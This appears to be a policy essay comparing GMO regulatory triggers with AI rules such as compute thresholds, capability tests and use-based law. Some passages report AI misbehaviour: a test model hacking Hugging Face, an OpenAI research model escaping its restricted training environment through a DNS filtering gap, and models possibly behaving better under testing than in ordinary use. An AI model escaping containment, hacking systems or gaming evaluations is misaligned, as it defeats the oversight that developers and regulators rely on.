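Wang and colleagues accept technical proxies as a last resort, under three conditions. Rules about uses and outcomes must be demonstrably impractical for the risk in question. The risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. The benefits of a proxy-based rule must also outweigh its harms, such as burdens on harmless uses.

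They compare the first condition with nuclear safety, where governments control materials and facilities in advance because a meltdown is irreversible. Their example of the second is fake sexual images of real people, which image generators can produce so cheaply and quickly that a law might require filters in the generators. Their example of the third is facial recognition, which some cities have banned after deciding that the danger to privacy exceeds the gains in security. They also want legislators to write regular reviews into the law, because a threshold such as 10^26 operations can soon become outdated.

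The exception could be large. Wang and colleagues count the use of AI to make biological weapons and the loss of control over advanced systems among catastrophic risks, and say these dangers call for action before the harm occurs. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk and the bills in Congress target much the same dangers, so someone could accept the whole argument against model-level rules and still support these laws.

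It is harder to say whether the laws meet the conditions. The paper requires the potential harm to be "evidence-based", but it also acknowledges that there is often little or no historical data on catastrophes. A strict reading of "evidence-based" would exclude the risks for which, according to the paper, waiting is most dangerous.

For biological weapons, Wang and colleagues add that laws can regulate more than the AI model. An attacker also needs biological materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so governments can screen orders for dangerous materials and license laboratories. These measures may protect less well if AI helps people make a weapon from uncontrolled materials. Wang and colleagues would have regulators study every step in making a weapon and decide where a rule would do the most good.

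### Ng's electric motor

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, makes a simpler case against regulating models, without mentioning GMOs. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he distinguishes a technology, such as the electric motor, from its applications, such as a blender or an electric car. He argues that a government can work out what could go wrong with a blender but can say little of use about motors in general. He likens regulating large AI models to regulating powerful motors. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could power machinery in a laboratory that makes a biological weapon, so he thinks the law should cover the weapon rather than the motor.

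The White House had made almost the same comparison, using electricity, in its 1992 statement on biotechnology. Ng's position corresponds to use-based regulation. He would presumably reject a rule about a model's dangerous capabilities, although such a rule would also be based on the finished product.

Ng returned to the motor analogy in 2024 to oppose SB-1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he argues that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would close or make motors too small to be useful. That would prevent guided bombs, but the public would also lose dialysis machines. He credits the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the principle that safety is a property of applications. According to Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?*, they argue that safeguards inside a model do little against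 determined attackers, who can get around them, and may make the model less useful to everyone else.

The motor comparison works well for a hiring tool or a diagnostic program, where a company has chosen a purpose, but less well for a general assistant. If someone asks a general assistant for help with a pathogen, a regulator may have no separate application to inspect. Ng partly allows for this, because he would put stricter requirements on a company whose chatbot reaches 100 million users than on a project with 100 users. But the number of users is also a proxy, and it would miss a dangerous model that only a few people can use.

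His argument also depends on a low estimate of catastrophic risk. He estimates a one in ten million chance that a rogue AI wipes out humanity within a century by multiplying three rough guesses, and calls the calculation hypothetical. A reader who thinks the chance is much higher has less reason to wait until a model becomes an application before regulating it.

### Australia's Gene Technology Act

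Yusoff, who is mainly concerned with AI in health care, argues that the AI Act places too much trust in companies. Under the Act, providers decide which risk category their own systems belong to, and providers of high-risk systems run their own risk management, although outside bodies check some of them. In one of Yusoff's examples, an app that estimates fertility from body temperature can change category depending on whether its stated purpose is conception or contraception. A note-taking tool for doctors may count as minimal-risk, yet it can affect treatment if it writes an invented detail into a patient's record.

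He prefers the approach of Australia's Gene Technology Act, in force since June 2001. The Act prohibits every "dealing" with a GMO, including making, breeding, supplying and possessing one, unless the dealing falls into a permitted category. Oversight therefore begins in the laboratory, before there is anything to sell.

| Stream | What it covers | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Basic laboratory methods, with no release | The regulator reviews the list of exempt dealings |
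| Notifiable low-risk | Contained work of kinds already judged low-risk | A biosafety committee at the institution, which reports to the regulator |
| Licence | Other contained work, and releases into the environment | The regulator, case by case |
| Emergency | Responses to an imminent threat, such as a disease outbreak | The minister, on the regulator's advice |

For the main kinds of licence, an independent Gene Technology Regulator prepares a plan of 40 to 80 pages that assesses the risks and sets conditions. The regulator must consult a technical committee, made up mostly of scientists, and can also ask an ethics committee for advice. The public can comment on draft plans before a GMO is released. The risk analysis excludes the GMO's economic benefits. Ministers oversee the scheme as a whole but take no part in individual applications.

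Yusoff thinks a process trigger suits a technology whose risks are uncertain. It lets regulators examine products that turn out to be dangerous in unexpected ways, whereas a list of dangerous traits covers only those known in advance. An official review in 2018 supported Australia's process trigger partly because it lets officials monitor products that "do not yet have a history of safe use". Regulators can then loosen oversight as they gain experience. In 2011, Australia stopped requiring licences for many trials of modified-cell therapies and left them to institutional committees, a change that experts credit with attracting trials to the country.

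By contrast, Yusoff calls the AI Act a "product trigger", because its duties begin when a company is about to put a finished system on the market. The label fits the rules on uses of AI better than the rules on general-purpose models, because a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, and it can know this before training ends. Yusoff also uses the term to describe when oversight starts, whereas in American biotechnology policy the distinction between product and process determined what officials should examine. He can therefore criticise the AI Act as product-based while Wang and colleagues object to compute thresholds like the one it contains.

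Powles and Yusoff (2024) presented the case to a wider audience in *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*, while the Australian government was consulting on mandatory rules for high-risk AI. They responded to the objection that AI is already too widespread to regulate by arguing that the methods of molecular biology are widespread too. The regulator still oversees them all, and uses the exempt and low-risk streams to avoid delaying routine research. The Productivity Commission argues the opposite in *The right approach to AI regulation*, saying that new rules should be technology-neutral whenever possible because rules for a specific technology will probably be obsolete within a few years.

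Scale is a serious difficulty. By March 2025 the regulator had assessed 944 applications in the two main licence streams, about 40 a year, and had approved almost 15,000 notifiable low-risk dealings. People can find new uses for a single foundation model every day. Yusoff suggests starting with one sector and setting up AI safety committees inside institutions such as hospitals, modelled on the 231 biosafety committees that handle much of the gene-technology work. That might be manageable, but officials would still have to decide what counts as a dealing with AI. Training a large model fairly clearly counts, and a nurse typing a question into a chatbot probably doesn't, but many activities between these two are harder to classify.

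Powles and Yusoff wrote that regulating a promising technology until it has a record of safe use does not stop innovation but "saves it". A year later, Yusoff was more cautious. He accepted that the Australian approach would probably slow the development and uptake of AI, but he thinks protecting patients justifies the delay. The scheme's record does not show whether the process trigger justifies it. Decades of research have found that engineered organisms are no riskier in themselves than conventional ones, so Australia might also have had few accidents under a much lighter law. Several of the features Yusoff admires most, including the independent regulator, the expert committees and the public consultation, would work just as well with a product trigger.

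## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

Each kind of GMO trigger has a rough counterpart in AI law.

| Trigger | GMO example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Process | EU directive: organisms made with recombinant DNA | AI Act: models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP |
| Trait | Canada: plants with novel traits | Capability threshold: models that could help a novice make a biological weapon |
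| Use | US law: foods and pesticides | AI Act: hiring tools and medical devices |

Some AI companies already apply capability thresholds to their own models. Under the approach described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer names in advance the capabilities that would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. Evaluators can then compare how often novices complete the main steps of a simulated attack with and without the model's help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, reports early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework. The model was not yet on sale, so a regulator would have had no applications of it to inspect.

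A trained model is a finished product, so someone who thinks a product's traits should trigger regulation could consistently want governments to test models for dangerous capabilities instead of regulating applications. To argue from the GMO case to rules for applications, Ng and Wang and colleagues must also claim that the danger depends mostly on what people use a model for. The difference between a product and its use rarely mattered for crops, because a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape has few uses and its traits largely determine what can go wrong in the field. With a foundation model, the same ability may be harmless in one use and dangerous in another.

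The match between compute and technique is looser. European law applies when a laboratory has used a certain technique, while a compute threshold applies when training a model has used more than a set amount of an ordinary input. Developers who train with more compute tend to get more capable models, but nobody expects a plant to be more dangerous because a laboratory spent longer splicing its genes.

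### Is compute a poor guide to danger?

The case against Europe's process trigger rests largely on research showing that engineered crops are no riskier in themselves than conventional ones. There is a stronger case for using compute as a trigger in AI rules. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) set out the usual argument in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a think-tank paper supported by Amazon and Microsoft. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, which can do more damage if misused and will probably attract more users. Developers can also measure compute early, and outsiders can check it. But Meyers and his co-authors doubt that compute will remain a good proxy.

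A rough calculation shows why. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the training procedure performs about four more to work out the correction. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

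6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute was nearly four times the EU threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model with compute below the threshold after about nine months, and with about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP after a year.

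The sixfold rate is an average and may not fit every model. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

The type of risk determines whether it matters that models with older capabilities fall below a fixed threshold. The AI Act defines "high-impact" capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model that led the field in 2024 might no longer qualify anyway. But a model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous even after better models exist, so each year a fixed threshold leaves out more models that pose this kind of danger.

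Recent figures from Anthropic support the doubts about compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, although he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports.

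These figures are more of a problem for California than for Europe, because a model can fall below 10^26 and still be well above 10^25. California's SB 53, the narrower law that the governor signed after vetoing SB-1047, uses the higher number. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply when a model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

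Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, which it expects to bring more of its own models under regulation. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would raise costs for smaller developers. He puts the leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times the recommended threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some very capable models are much closer to the threshold than that.

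Defenders of the EU threshold can reply that it only creates a presumption, and that the Commission can designate models below it or change it. Meyers and colleagues point out that under the Act, a provider's challenge is meant to succeed only "exceptionally", while the Commission can add models fairly easily. They infer that legislators worried more about missing a dangerous model than about catching a harmless one.

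But the Commission can designate only the models it knows about. The Act's model rules do not require a provider to report serious incidents, even fatal ones, if its model lacks systemic-risk status. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, widens this gap. The Commission's guidelines treat a distilled model as part of the original if the original provider made it, but not if another company did. Compute is still a better guide to danger than the use of recombinant DNA was. It is most useful for choosing which models to test, much as the EU's 2026 plant regulation uses technique to choose which plants to check. Legislators would have to revise the compute threshold often.

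### Hazards before any application exists

Ng and Wang and colleagues would mostly rely on rules about uses, such as those for hiring and medical devices, but these rules apply only once someone puts a model to use, and some hazards arise earlier. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. It had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web addresses into numerical ones, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the company's new safeguards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI reviews a model before staff can use it and again before release.

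The incident involved no job applicants, patients or customers, so a law on hiring or medical tools would not have applied. A capability test just before release would have come too late. Laws against hacking might apply if a model broke into someone else's computers, but only after the damage, and they generally require a person who intended the break-in. A compute threshold can take effect sooner, because a developer can estimate the compute before training begins. This is a better argument for a process trigger than any Europe had for crops. Biotechnology does offer a precedent for regulating this early, since the American guidelines of 1976 covered laboratory experiments with recombinant DNA long before anyone had an engineered crop to sell.

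Tests of a model cannot replace rules on its uses. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare foundation models to Swiss army knives and, like Wang and colleagues, argue that the harm depends on how people use them. Companies that build on a model add their own software and safeguards, which can make the model safer or more dangerous than it was when tested.

Testers can also look for the wrong things. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) compare tests of AI models with bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis. Those stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell add that training may teach an advanced model to behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

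Governments can use both kinds of rule at once, as they do with knives. Many restrict carrying certain knives, such as switchblades, because of their size or form, while airports ban almost any knife from the cabin and hospitals count their scalpels so that none is left inside a patient. Existing law may be nearly enough for a biased hiring tool, but it is a much less convincing answer to a model that escapes its training environment.

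### Spread, change and evidence

A seed company cannot easily recall a plant that has spread, as the golf-course grass in Oregon showed. Model weights, the numbers a developer obtains by training, are just as hard to recall once anyone can download them. In some ways they are harder to contain, because a plant needs a suitable climate and can pass its genes only to compatible relatives, while an exact copy of the weights can run anywhere with enough hardware.

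A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw a model almost at once, but it still has to protect the weights from theft. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug usually poses little danger on a shelf, whereas someone could steal and use an unreleased model. The risk therefore depends heavily on how a company stores and releases a model, which a compute threshold does not measure.

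Both technologies change after approval. Breeders cross an approved gene into many local varieties, but the inserted DNA normally stays the same and a laboratory can identify it. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, is less predictable. It can adapt a model to medical notes or remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A developer can also connect the model to new tools without changing its weights.

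European guidelines also use compute as a rough guide to who is responsible for a modified model. A company that modifies a model may become responsible as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the Llama model, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so the guideline would miss some of the most worrying changes.

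Engineered crops and AI differ most in the evidence about their risks. Farmers have grown engineered crops since the 1990s, and a study of a herbicide-tolerant maize from that decade can still help a regulator assess a similar maize today. AI models change so quickly that a safety test from 2024 is a poor guide to the models of 2026. Carpenter and Ezell draw a similar contrast between AI and medicines. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely it is. With the most advanced AI, experts cannot be sure they have identified all the possible harms.

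Critics of AI rules cannot yet cite anything like the decades of research available to critics of Europe's GMO law. Lawmakers did not have that research in 1990 either. The good record of engineered crops is not evidence that AI will be equally safe.

### Rules that use neither trigger

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht would prefer to regulate the companies that build advanced AI, and inputs such as data and compute, rather than AI products. He argues that product rules handle trade-offs badly, because the general knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor can also help a criminal. Product rules also miss models that a company uses only internally. He accepts that some scams and crimes would become easier under his approach.

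OpenAI's September incident supports Leicht's point about internal models. His other main example is less persuasive. He argues that if smartphones harmed teenagers' mental health, no review of a single phone or app would have revealed it. That is probably true, but a rule requiring phone makers to be more open about their plans would probably have missed the harm too. Legislators would still have to decide which companies to regulate. If they chose the ones that train models with more than a certain amount of compute, they would bring back the process trigger.

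Coglianese and Crum recommend management-based regulation, which requires a company to study the risks of its own product, plan how to control them and carry out the plan. Food-safety law often works this way, since a cannery and a dairy need different precautions. Coglianese and Crum think AI has too many uses for a single detailed rule to fit, and that officials would struggle to monitor results or enforce liability. The EU's GMO directive similarly has developers write their own risk assessments, but an authority must consent before they plant anything. Without that check, a management-based law depends heavily on the company's honesty, which is close to Yusoff's complaint about the AI Act. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that regulators would need ample resources and very good staff.

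Approval regulation gives officials more power. Carpenter and Ezell define it as a system in which a regulator requires tests and can use the results to block the next step. A drug company usually tests a molecule on animals, then on small groups of people, then on larger ones before it may sell the drug. GMO field trials follow a similar sequence. An AI regulator could require approval for a large training run, for some later modifications and for release. But even the drug system has trouble with follow-up after approval. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study them further.

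An AI regulator would also struggle to define what it was approving. A drug regulator approves a particular molecule. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft, Carpenter (2024) asks which adapted versions of a model should count as new products. If every fine-tuned version counts, officials will have too many to examine and may overlook a dangerous one, but if only a few count, dangerous versions may escape review. He suggests a standard set of tests that officials could adapt to each new variant. Someone would still have to decide how different a variant must be before its developer has to repeat the tests. With GMOs, the inserted gene helps officials recognise an approved crop after years of breeding, but AI has no equivalent.
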